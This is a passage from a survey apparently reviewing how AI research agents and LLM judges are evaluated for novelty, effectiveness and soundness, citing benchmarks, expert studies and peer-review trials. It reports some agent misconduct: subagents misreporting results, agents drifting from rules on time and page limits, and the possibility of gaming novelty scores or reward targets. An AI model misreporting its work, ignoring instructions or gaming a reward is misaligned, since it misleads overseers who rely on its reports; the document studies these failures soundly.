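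In another experiment, which used no labels, the judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model by the same developer, as a researcher might when testing a new system. Rewording the question changed 24% to 34% of the verdicts on average. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, ideas from Opus 4.5 won 38% of comparisons against Sonnet's own under one wording and 67% under another. With the GPT judges, win rates moved by at most 7 percentage points because many of the changed verdicts cancelled out. A published claim that one system's ideas are more novel than another's can therefore depend on how the researchers worded the question.

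### Scores that avoid the extremes

*Is this Idea Novel?* introduced RINoBench, a benchmark that tests how well models score the novelty of research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Its 1,381 ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and it includes only papers whose reviewers' ratings differed by at most one point. The correct score is the average of those ratings, sorted into five levels. The model receives the idea, a description of each level and the abstracts of about 25 related papers, and returns a score with a justification.

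GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Random guesses that used each score as often as the reviewers did would get about 20. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified an idea at the lowest level. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 levels on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time.

GPT-5's justifications looked much better, covering 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. This is weaker evidence of expert reasoning than it seems, because a language model wrote the reference justifications from the reviews and another model matched GPT-5's points against them. GPT-5 also made many additional points, and a longer list is more likely to include the reviewers' points.

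The scores treated as correct have problems too. ICLR's ratings covered "novelty and significance" together, which fits Liu and Zhai's finding that they partly measure quality. Sorting the average ratings into levels also puts some nearly identical averages in different levels, which lowers F1 even for a sensible judge. But these problems can't explain why the models almost never used the ends of the scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which experts rate weak ideas harshly and language models find almost everything acceptable.

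Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tried to correct this. They argue that a model's internal state contains a better judgement than the score it gives. Their method has three steps:

1. The model compares the idea with related papers in words, without giving a number.
2. When the reasoning ends, a program reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that its network computes. A simple classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, predicts the level from them.
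3. The program inserts the description of that level, and the model writes a justification to go with it.

Across nine open-weight models, the method's macro-F1 was on average 22.3% higher than the best alternative's, or about 4 points on the 100-point scale. Its scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, and the lowest was no better than random guessing that matches the true proportion of ideas at each level. Most of the models did identify some ideas at the lowest and highest levels, but their average error of 1.0 to 1.1 levels was no smaller than with ordinary prompts.

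Schopf and colleagues justify reading the activations at the end of the reasoning by comparing ten positions on the same test ideas. The classifier averaged only about 19 when it read activations from halfway through the reasoning, so some of the gain may come from picking the best position. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models don't provide.

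### Judges and experts on the same research questions

Reviewers' scores reflect experts' views on novelty only indirectly. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked experts and models to judge the same items. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. For each one, the models under test read the earlier papers that had influenced the authors and wrote five questions of their own.

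Two experts and two LLM judges compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one on 50 items and judged which was less obvious. The experts did not know the source of each question.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

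The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less striking because the model won whenever any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' single question. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, one of GPT-5.5's would score highest 83% of the time. The experts' preference is harder to dismiss because they favoured the authors' question even over the best of GPT-5.5's five.

Individual items were difficult for both the experts and the judges. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of them, but given their overall preferences, chance alone would produce agreement on about 49%. Agreement between an expert and a judge ranged from 22% to 40%, only 2 to 4 points above chance.

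The format mattered here as well. Both judges ranked one of GPT-5.5's questions above the authors' question in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49.1% when they saw the questions side by side.

The experts found many generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. The judges could detect these ties when asked about them directly, and rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources on 82% and 90% of the items, but their novelty scores didn't reflect this. When Sinhahajari and colleagues changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, Gemini's own ratings of the questions' originality and non-obviousness fell.

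The authors' questions are a demanding standard because they come from the most-cited tenth of papers in each field. The models that reconstructed them also had information about what the authors went on to do, while the question-writing models had only the earlier literature. The results show that the judges and experts had different preferences, but for these reasons they don't show that GPT-5.5's questions are worse than a typical researcher's.

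### Matching ideas with later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, replaces human opinion with what happened next. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 ideas with the help of papers from before June 2023 and another 100 without them. A program compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and counted those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.96 as matches. Each matching paper has an impact of

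impact = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is its citation count, rescaled from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea's score is the highest impact among its matches, or zero if it has none.

Ideas based on retrieved papers matched a later paper 81% of the time, compared with 42% for the other ideas, and had an average HindSight score 2.5 times as high. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on retrieved papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound novel.

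That correlation is poor evidence against the judge, because HindSight doesn't measure novelty. It never checks whether an idea existed before June 2023, so a copy of a 2022 paper on a popular topic could match several follow-ups and score well. An original idea that nobody pursued would get zero. Jiang acknowledges that the method favors conventional work and that the embeddings mainly capture similarity of topic.

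The time split is also flawed. Llama's training data extends to December 2023, six months into the period the model was supposed to predict, so the data may include some of the matching papers. This affects both groups of ideas, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than the scores are. HindSight is more useful for testing whether a system anticipates where a field is going than whether its ideas are new.

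### Uses that the evidence supports

The best argument for LLM judges is that human judgement is slow and expensive, and it is inconsistent too. The professor in Sternlicht and colleagues' study took about five hours to judge 30 pairs, while Opus 4.6 with low reasoning effort judged 308 ideas three times each for $2.59.

The newest models may also be better judges. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three experts on 72 ideas, without showing the experts which system had written each one. Averaged over six properties, including novelty, the model's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts', and the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another's. The correlation for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. GPT-6 Astra thus did about as well as another expert would, though if the experts' disagreements are random, a judge that captured their shared opinion perfectly would correlate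 at about 0.75 with each of them. The comparison also doesn't test whether GPT-6 Astra's scores would stay the same if the wording changed.

A language model judge is useful for sorting many ideas before people read the most promising ones, as long as someone also checks a sample of those it ranked low. It can also draft a list of overlaps with earlier papers for an expert to verify, since models are better at identifying relevant points than at turning them into a score.

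To compare two systems, the evaluator should use several wordings of the judging prompt and more than one judge model, present each pair in both orders, and have experts check a sample of the generated ideas. If a lead disappears when the prompt is reasonably reworded, it is not evidence of greater novelty. NanoResearch's lead in novelty on its own benchmark would need these checks.

A language model's novelty score is least suitable as a training target. On RQ-Bench, Gemini gave higher scores to narrower questions, which experts liked less, so a system trained to raise that score could learn to ask narrower questions.

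## How executability, effectiveness and novelty relate to one another

If new ideas usually worked, a novelty score would also be a rough forecast of effectiveness, and evaluators could skip one of the two measurements. The argument for reporting executability, effectiveness and novelty separately has three premises:

1. A run can have any of these properties without the others.
2. A high score on one property does not reliably predict a high score on another.
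3. A combined score hides which property is missing.

Premise 2 carries most of the weight, because if the scores always rose and fell together, one of them would be enough.

### Every combination can occur

| Finishes | Beats the baseline | New | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A new training objective beats a well-tuned baseline, and the system writes the paper. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A routine tuning run finds a better learning rate. |
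| Yes | No | Yes | A new way of choosing training data runs correctly but lowers accuracy. |
| Yes | No | No | The system reinvents a published method that is weaker than the baseline. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The new objective wins, but the manuscript doesn't compile. |
| No | Yes | No | The better learning rate wins, but the budget runs out before the writing stage. |
| No | No | Yes | A new idea loses in its first experiment, and the system stops there. |
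| No | No | No | An old idea loses in its first experiment, and the system stops there. |

Effectiveness depends partly on executability. If an experiment never runs, the method's effectiveness is unknown, not zero. An unfinished run can beat the baseline only if it fails after the experiments, as 24 of GPT-4o's projects did in the 2024 trials of The AI Scientist.

On optimisation tasks, most finished runs seem to improve something with known techniques. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks such as speeding up a program or improving a trained model. Each task came with a working but deliberately weak solution, and each model had three runs per task. The models scored between 0.880 and 0.967 out of 1 for execution, which measured whether each saved version ran and gave correct results, with deductions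 for build errors.

The researchers then took the best of the three solutions for every model and task, which gave 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them by type, and people checked each one it had labelled novel and confirmed only three. The true number may be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the solutions that Opus 4.8 had put in other categories. A weak starting point also leaves a lot of room for improvement by ordinary engineering, so novelty could be more common on other kinds of task.

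### Ratings before and after researchers carried out the ideas

The best evidence on whether ideas that look novel also work comes from two linked studies with human experts. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write one research idea about prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 49 ideas on the same topics, chosen from 4,000 drafts per topic. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the agent had produced them.

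On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether the analysis counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility (6.34 for the model, 6.61 for people) and expected effectiveness (5.47 and 5.13) were not significant.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

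The reviewers' scores for novelty and expected effectiveness had a correlation of 0.36, while novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated (−0.07). Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so a high overall score was a poor guide to whether anyone could carry out the proposal.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested some of these ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one anonymous idea within their preferred topics; 24 of the ideas came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average executing their idea and submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results blind.

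| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | p-value for the difference in change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.004 |

Novelty ratings fell by 1.05 points for the model's ideas and 0.01 for the human ones, and effectiveness ratings fell by 1.88 and 0.05 respectively. The model's ideas lost significantly more on all four ratings. They started with a significant lead and ended slightly behind on every rating, but none of the final differences was significant when each project counted once. The study is too small to show that the model's ideas turned out worse than the human ones.

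### Whether the executors caused the drop

One possible explanation is that the executors damaged the model's ideas by changing them. They were allowed to change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they had to list every change for approval. Their changes, such as switching to a newer model or adding a baseline, averaged 3.1 per model idea and 2.9 per human idea.

The most serious change affected six of the model's ideas, which called for people to judge the outputs. The executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out these six projects, the remaining model ideas still lost 1.11 points on novelty and 1.92 on effectiveness, and the differences from the human ideas remained significant. Reviewers also found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.42 for the model's ideas, 6.48 for the human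 ones) and their code equally good.

The executors spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113. This may have put those ideas at a slight disadvantage, but the code ratings were equal, so the effect was probably small.

The drop in effectiveness for model ideas is probably overstated for another reason. By chance, the model ideas that people carried out had higher expected effectiveness than model ideas in general (6.00 compared with about 5.5), while the human ideas carried out had lower expected effectiveness than human ideas in general (4.83 compared with 5.10). Measured from the averages of the full 2024 groups, the drop would be about 1.4 points instead of 1.88 for model ideas, and about 0.3 instead of 0.05 for human ideas. The significance test allows for this kind of chance variation, but the size of the gap is less certain than one might infer from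 the p-value.

The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change the earlier literature. Relevant papers may have appeared between the two reviews, but they would have affected the human ideas too. More likely, the reviewers weren't rating novelty alone. They had to judge whether an idea "brings fresh insights", which partly depends on the results, and projects that lost more on effectiveness also tended to lose more on novelty (correlation 0.43). Part of the model's lead in 2024 may therefore have reflected results that reviewers expected but the projects didn't produce.

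### How well the early ratings predicted the later ones

For effectiveness, the correlation between an idea's ratings before and after execution was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For novelty, it was −0.02 and −0.08, respectively. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation is possible. Still, picking the proposals with the highest 2024 scores would have done little to identify those that rated well after execution.

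After execution, novelty and effectiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.29, so one explained about 8% of the variation in the other. The true correlation may be even lower, because the same reviewers gave both scores and may have rated papers they liked generously on everything.

Polished text can also mislead a judge about a single idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared them with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and giving it access to earlier literature did not prevent this.

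Both studies by Si and colleagues used a model from June 2024 and covered only ideas about prompting. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human executors. In their 2026 study, Si and colleagues tested newer models' ideas with an automated executor but did not use it to test a matched set of human proposals.

The closest newer comparisons assess only proposals, not completed research. In *IdeaTaste*, proposals from language models trailed human papers by 11 points in overall rating, whether or not they matched a published human paper. On execution, however, the gap was wider for proposals that didn't match one (15 points) than for those that did (8 points). *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 30 expert evaluations on a scale from 0 to 5. Plans about AI and plans about climate both averaged 4.0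 for novelty, but the AI plans averaged 3.8 for feasibility and the climate plans 2.2. The exact figures mean little with so few evaluations, but this is another case in which equally novel plans differed greatly in feasibility.

### Novelty and measured gains

All these studies relied on reviewers' opinions of effectiveness. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) instead compared novelty ratings with measured results on research competition tasks, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data. It measured effectiveness by normalised gain. The best agent, which used an early version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, averaged 9.3% of the top human gain.

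OpenAI's o1 rated how innovative each solution was, from 1 to 5, after reading a description of the idea and the code. The correlation between these ratings and effectiveness was −0.06, so each was almost useless for predicting the other.

This result shows that o1's ratings did not help identify the solutions that performed best, but it does not show that the ratings were wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a solution's effectiveness does not establish how novel it is. The correlation would be close to zero if o1 had judged novelty perfectly and new ideas succeeded exactly as often as old ones. It would also be close to zero if o1 had rated the solutions at random, whatever the true relation between novelty and success. Telling these cases apart would require reliable novelty labels for the same solutions.

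Weak implementation may have hidden some of the value of good ideas. The GPT-4o agent's average gain was 3.5% of the human gain when it worked from ideas from top human competitors and published papers, compared with 5.4% when it had to find its own. Over repeated attempts, however, the human ideas improved its chances of reaching at least 5%. These agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer agent might turn the same ideas into larger gains.

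The August 2026 creativity study by Bhushan and colleagues found a similar separation between novelty and effectiveness on ten data-science competitions. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty relative to the public human solutions, while notebooks at gold-medal level averaged 0.74. Yet only 17 of GPT-5's 80 runs reached medal level. Within a run, a solution that differed more from the agent's earlier ones was no more likely to raise the score. The correlation between this difference and the change in score was −0.02 for GPT-5 and between −0.03 and 0.06 for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

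The agents also produced 92 solutions that were in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. In 87% of these cases the agent then refined the same approach, but the median change in performance was zero. In one run on recognising diseases in cassava leaves, the agent's fourth solution reached the maximum novelty score, and the agent kept refining that approach with no change in accuracy.

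A control experiment shows that a solution can easily score high on novelty without being useful. The researchers scored working solutions to one competition as if they were entries in another competition with a different type of data. Their novelty scores averaged 2.39, well above those of the agents' real entries. This supports the paper's claim that the agents' entries were not novel merely because they were irrelevant to the task, but it also means that an agent could raise its novelty score by solving the wrong problem.

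In the human notebooks, by contrast, average novelty rose with medal level, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. The notebooks were written after the competitions had ended, and the comparison leaves out everyone who missed a medal, so it cannot show that trying something new usually improves results. But it suggests that skilled people can turn new approaches into better results more often than these agents did.

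### Stronger systems can be better at everything

The scores are more closely related across systems than across ideas. With NanoResearch's first-round scores, the correlation between novelty and effectiveness across the five systems in the NanoResearch comparison was 0.90, or 0.65 without AI-Researcher. In the creativity study, GPT-5 beat Qwen3-32B on all three properties when both used the same agent software. More of its attempts ran successfully (45.0% vs. 26.2%), its solutions were more novel (1.42 vs. 0.84), and more of its runs reached medal level (21.3% vs. 10.9%).

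We would expect this if a more capable model both writes better code and considers a wider range of methods. It is an exception to premise 2. If two systems are very unequal, any of the three scores may be enough to tell which is better. But five systems and one pair of models are little evidence, and the relation doesn't help with choosing among ideas from the same system.

Systems with similar average results can also have different strengths. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same average result (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 was better at producing working code (0.958 compared with 0.889). Gemini was better at keeping its best solution and recovering from changes that made things worse (0.920 compared with 0.858), so the developers of the two systems would need to fix different problems.

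### When someone needs a single number

An invented example shows what an average conceals. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and effectiveness is the normalised gain.

| | Executability | Effectiveness | Novelty | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| System B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Systems A and B have the same average score across executability, effectiveness and novelty. System A finishes almost every run but achieves little, so its developers should work on finding better methods. System B has better ideas and larger gains but fails in 60% of its runs, so its developers should work on reliability.

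A combined score is needed to rank systems on a leaderboard and to give reinforcement learning one reward for each attempt, but it is still worth publishing the executability, effectiveness and novelty scores separately. Readers can't recover the three scores from an average, and they need all three to calculate whatever other combination suits their purpose.

**Weighted sums** multiply each score by its importance and add the results. The ranking then depends on the weights:

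| Weights for executability, effectiveness and novelty | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

A laboratory that runs a system unattended might reasonably choose the second row, and one that can easily restart failed runs might choose the third. The scales of the scores matter as much as their weights. Normalised gain can fall far below zero, as with the −5.0 in ResearchGym, and one such value would outweigh the other two scores. A weighted sum also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. That may be acceptable for completion and novelty, but a large reported gain should never offset invented data.

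**Gates** avoid this kind of trade by applying conditions to each paper in turn. An evaluator could first discard papers that misreport their experiments, then those whose method doesn't beat the baseline on a held-out test, and finally those whose idea isn't new. Integrity comes first because a reported gain isn't evidence if the experiment didn't happen. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of innovation by AI agents, partly follows this approach: it scores performance gain and novelty separately but treats high novelty as important only when the gain is substantial.

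Gates also give the number of runs that meet all three criteria, which cannot be calculated from three separate averages. Suppose 40 of a system's 100 runs beat the baseline and 30 contain a new idea. The number that do both could be anywhere from 0 to 30, and would be about 12 if the two were unrelated. Evaluators should therefore report this joint count alongside the separate scores.

A gate's disadvantage is that it discards everything that falls just short. It also discards honest reports that a new idea failed, which could save other researchers from trying it. Gates are better for deciding which methods to adopt than for judging which papers added to the field's knowledge.

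**Removing only the beaten systems** requires no weights or thresholds. A system drops out if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining systems form the Pareto front. Systems A and B would both remain, but a System C with scores of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50 would drop out because B scores higher on all three measures.

In the NanoResearch comparison, only NanoResearch would remain. If only the other four systems were compared, DeepScientist, EvoScientist and AI Scientist-v2 would remain because each leads on one measure, and AI-Researcher would drop out.

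This method often leaves a long list. If ten systems had unrelated scores, about three would remain on average with two measures and about five with three. A system that finishes every run but never improves anything could also stay on the list. With small samples the list is unstable, since one more finished run out of 20 can bring a system back. The method can rule systems out, but a buyer who needs just one still has to decide which measure matters most.

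Training is the hardest case because the reward must be a single number, and the model will exploit whatever that number leaves out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes automated research experiments that rewarded only effectiveness, and suggests also rewarding novelty and interestingness. This might counter the narrowing towards two simple changes in Si and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but the RQ-Bench results suggest that a language model's novelty score is a poor training target.

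It is safer to reward measured gains, give nothing for papers that fail an integrity check, and keep novelty out of the reward. Developers would still track novelty, along with completion and the variety of ideas, so that they can stop if the reward rises while the ideas become less novel or more alike.

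## Judging the finished paper as a whole

Several developers have cited conference reviewers' recommendations to accept or reject their systems' papers as evidence that the systems can do research. Reviewers of a whole paper can judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the answer matters, and whether the conclusions follow from the results, which the criteria of executability, effectiveness and novelty leave out.

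*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives examples of papers that fall short in these ways. An agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions within a broad assigned area, societal problems that open data could help to study. It finished all five runs, and a reviewing agent reran the code and reproduced the numbers every time. But one draft tested a correction where there was little to correct, so the lack of an effect was largely predictable. Another reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, although shuffled data had changed the results about as much. Fujimura considers the choice of question the system's weakest point.

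A single verdict doesn't show why reviewers accepted or rejected a paper. They may reject it for an old idea, a weak result or bad writing. They may also accept it without learning that its numbers don't match the logs or that the system needed 50 attempts to produce it.

### Acceptance by human reviewers

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, putting it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw all three. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

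People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers, but the one-in-three success rate applies only to the papers they selected, not to all of the system's runs.

The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and no more than one 22% of the time. The workshop was looking for interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported one, so it didn't have to improve on a baseline. Lu and colleagues' own reviewers concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

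EvoScientist, one of the systems in the NanoResearch comparison, had a better record. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) submitted six of its papers to a track for AI-written research at the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists. The track accepted all six, and two won awards. It accepted only 26 of 82 submissions overall, so the chance of six randomly chosen submissions all being accepted was about 1 in 1,500.

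Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the papers were competing with other AI-written work. Lyu and colleagues also selected the six ideas, and an AI reviewer assessed the papers alongside human reviewers. The acceptances are also little evidence of reliability, since only about 22% of the system's attempts to code its proposed methods ran successfully in a separate test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review is a weak test even at leading conferences. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line.

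A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, which is another form of best-of-N reporting. An announcement should therefore state how many papers the developer submitted and how many runs it took to produce them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* adds that publication systems rely on authors to check their work before submitting it, which may not happen when agents write a paper unattended.

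### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues calibrated the Automated Reviewer by comparing its verdicts with ICLR's decisions. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the underlying model might have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, after the model's training data ended. As a human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which measured how well one committee's decisions matched another's.

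The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
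| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee on balanced accuracy, but the committee rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those that ICLR had rejected. Wrongly accepting papers is the worse error when most papers are weak. If only 10% of a system's papers deserved acceptance, the 2025 error rates imply that only 15% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it.

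The calibration also used conference submissions, most of which people presumably wrote. Good writing may be a sign of careful work in those papers, but it is a weaker sign when a language model writes every paper fluently. Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer's scores rise with newer models and with more computing power per paper. Equal leniency toward every paper wouldn't cause this rise, but better writing could explain part of it.

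### Whether model reviewers notice unsound work

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise a flawed study before anyone runs it. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and kept only papers whose reviewers had rated the soundness clearly high or clearly low. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

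With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. Average balanced accuracy was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second, so the stricter prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds, and GPT-5.4 rejected every one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 69%.

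The conference reviewers had seen the results, which can expose flaws that a proposal doesn't, so Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. They do detect blatant faults. GPT-5.4's approval rate for 100 sound proposals fell from 77% to 1% when the experiments were replaced with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis.

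A finished paper contains more evidence than a proposal, but some of that evidence may be false. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers with hidden faults in their methods. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who also had the records of the work. The lower figure is barely better than guessing on a balanced set. In another study the paper cites, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to deceive them.

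*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models' reviews correlate weakly with human judgements and tend to give inflated scores. This matters for *ScientistTwo*, because two AI reviewers scored its papers higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. One of these reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, also recommended accepting early drafts of two papers that human experts later rejected.

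### Shadow evaluations by the original authors

Those two papers come from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, published in August 2026. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other is about building a detector for changes in the character of the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables.

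Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had $3,000 for calls to the model, additional credit for GPUs and access to the web. It was given five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could request reviews from another copy of the model that saw only the PDF, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers also intervened to fix a software bug and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

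| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure:

- **Poor judgement of the standard.** The agents tested their ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings. After a few signals from inside TabPFN had proved useless, one agent concluded that no useful signal existed.
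- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.
- **Too little backtracking.** The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
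- **Instruction drift.** As the runs went on, the agents ignored rules about exploration time, outside reviews and length. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired failing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting.

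Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. In Lee and colleagues' item-by-item check, by contrast, all 15 papers by the same model failed on integrity. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while Lee and colleagues also counted careless mismatches.

### How much two rejections can show

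The agents had no acceptances in two attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 66% for their success rate. At an acceptance rate of 32%, like that of ICLR's main conference in 2025, two typical submissions by human researchers would both be rejected 46% of the time. The low scores and detailed criticisms are therefore better evidence than the number of rejections. They show that these two papers were poor, but not how often agents would fail on other questions.

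The graders may have preferred their own approach. They also co-authored the evaluation and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. However, the agents' own AI reviewer, which had no competing paper to defend, raised many of the same objections, including the hand-picked data and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals.

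The AI reviewer usually called the drafts a "weak reject", so the human graders were harsher. It's unclear who was better calibrated, because the AI reviewer never had a good paper to judge. A fairer test of the graders would give them papers by both people and agents on the same question, without saying who wrote each one.

OpenClaw is unlikely to explain the failures, though the evidence is one repeat run on one question. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent found a dataset with real changes in the data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

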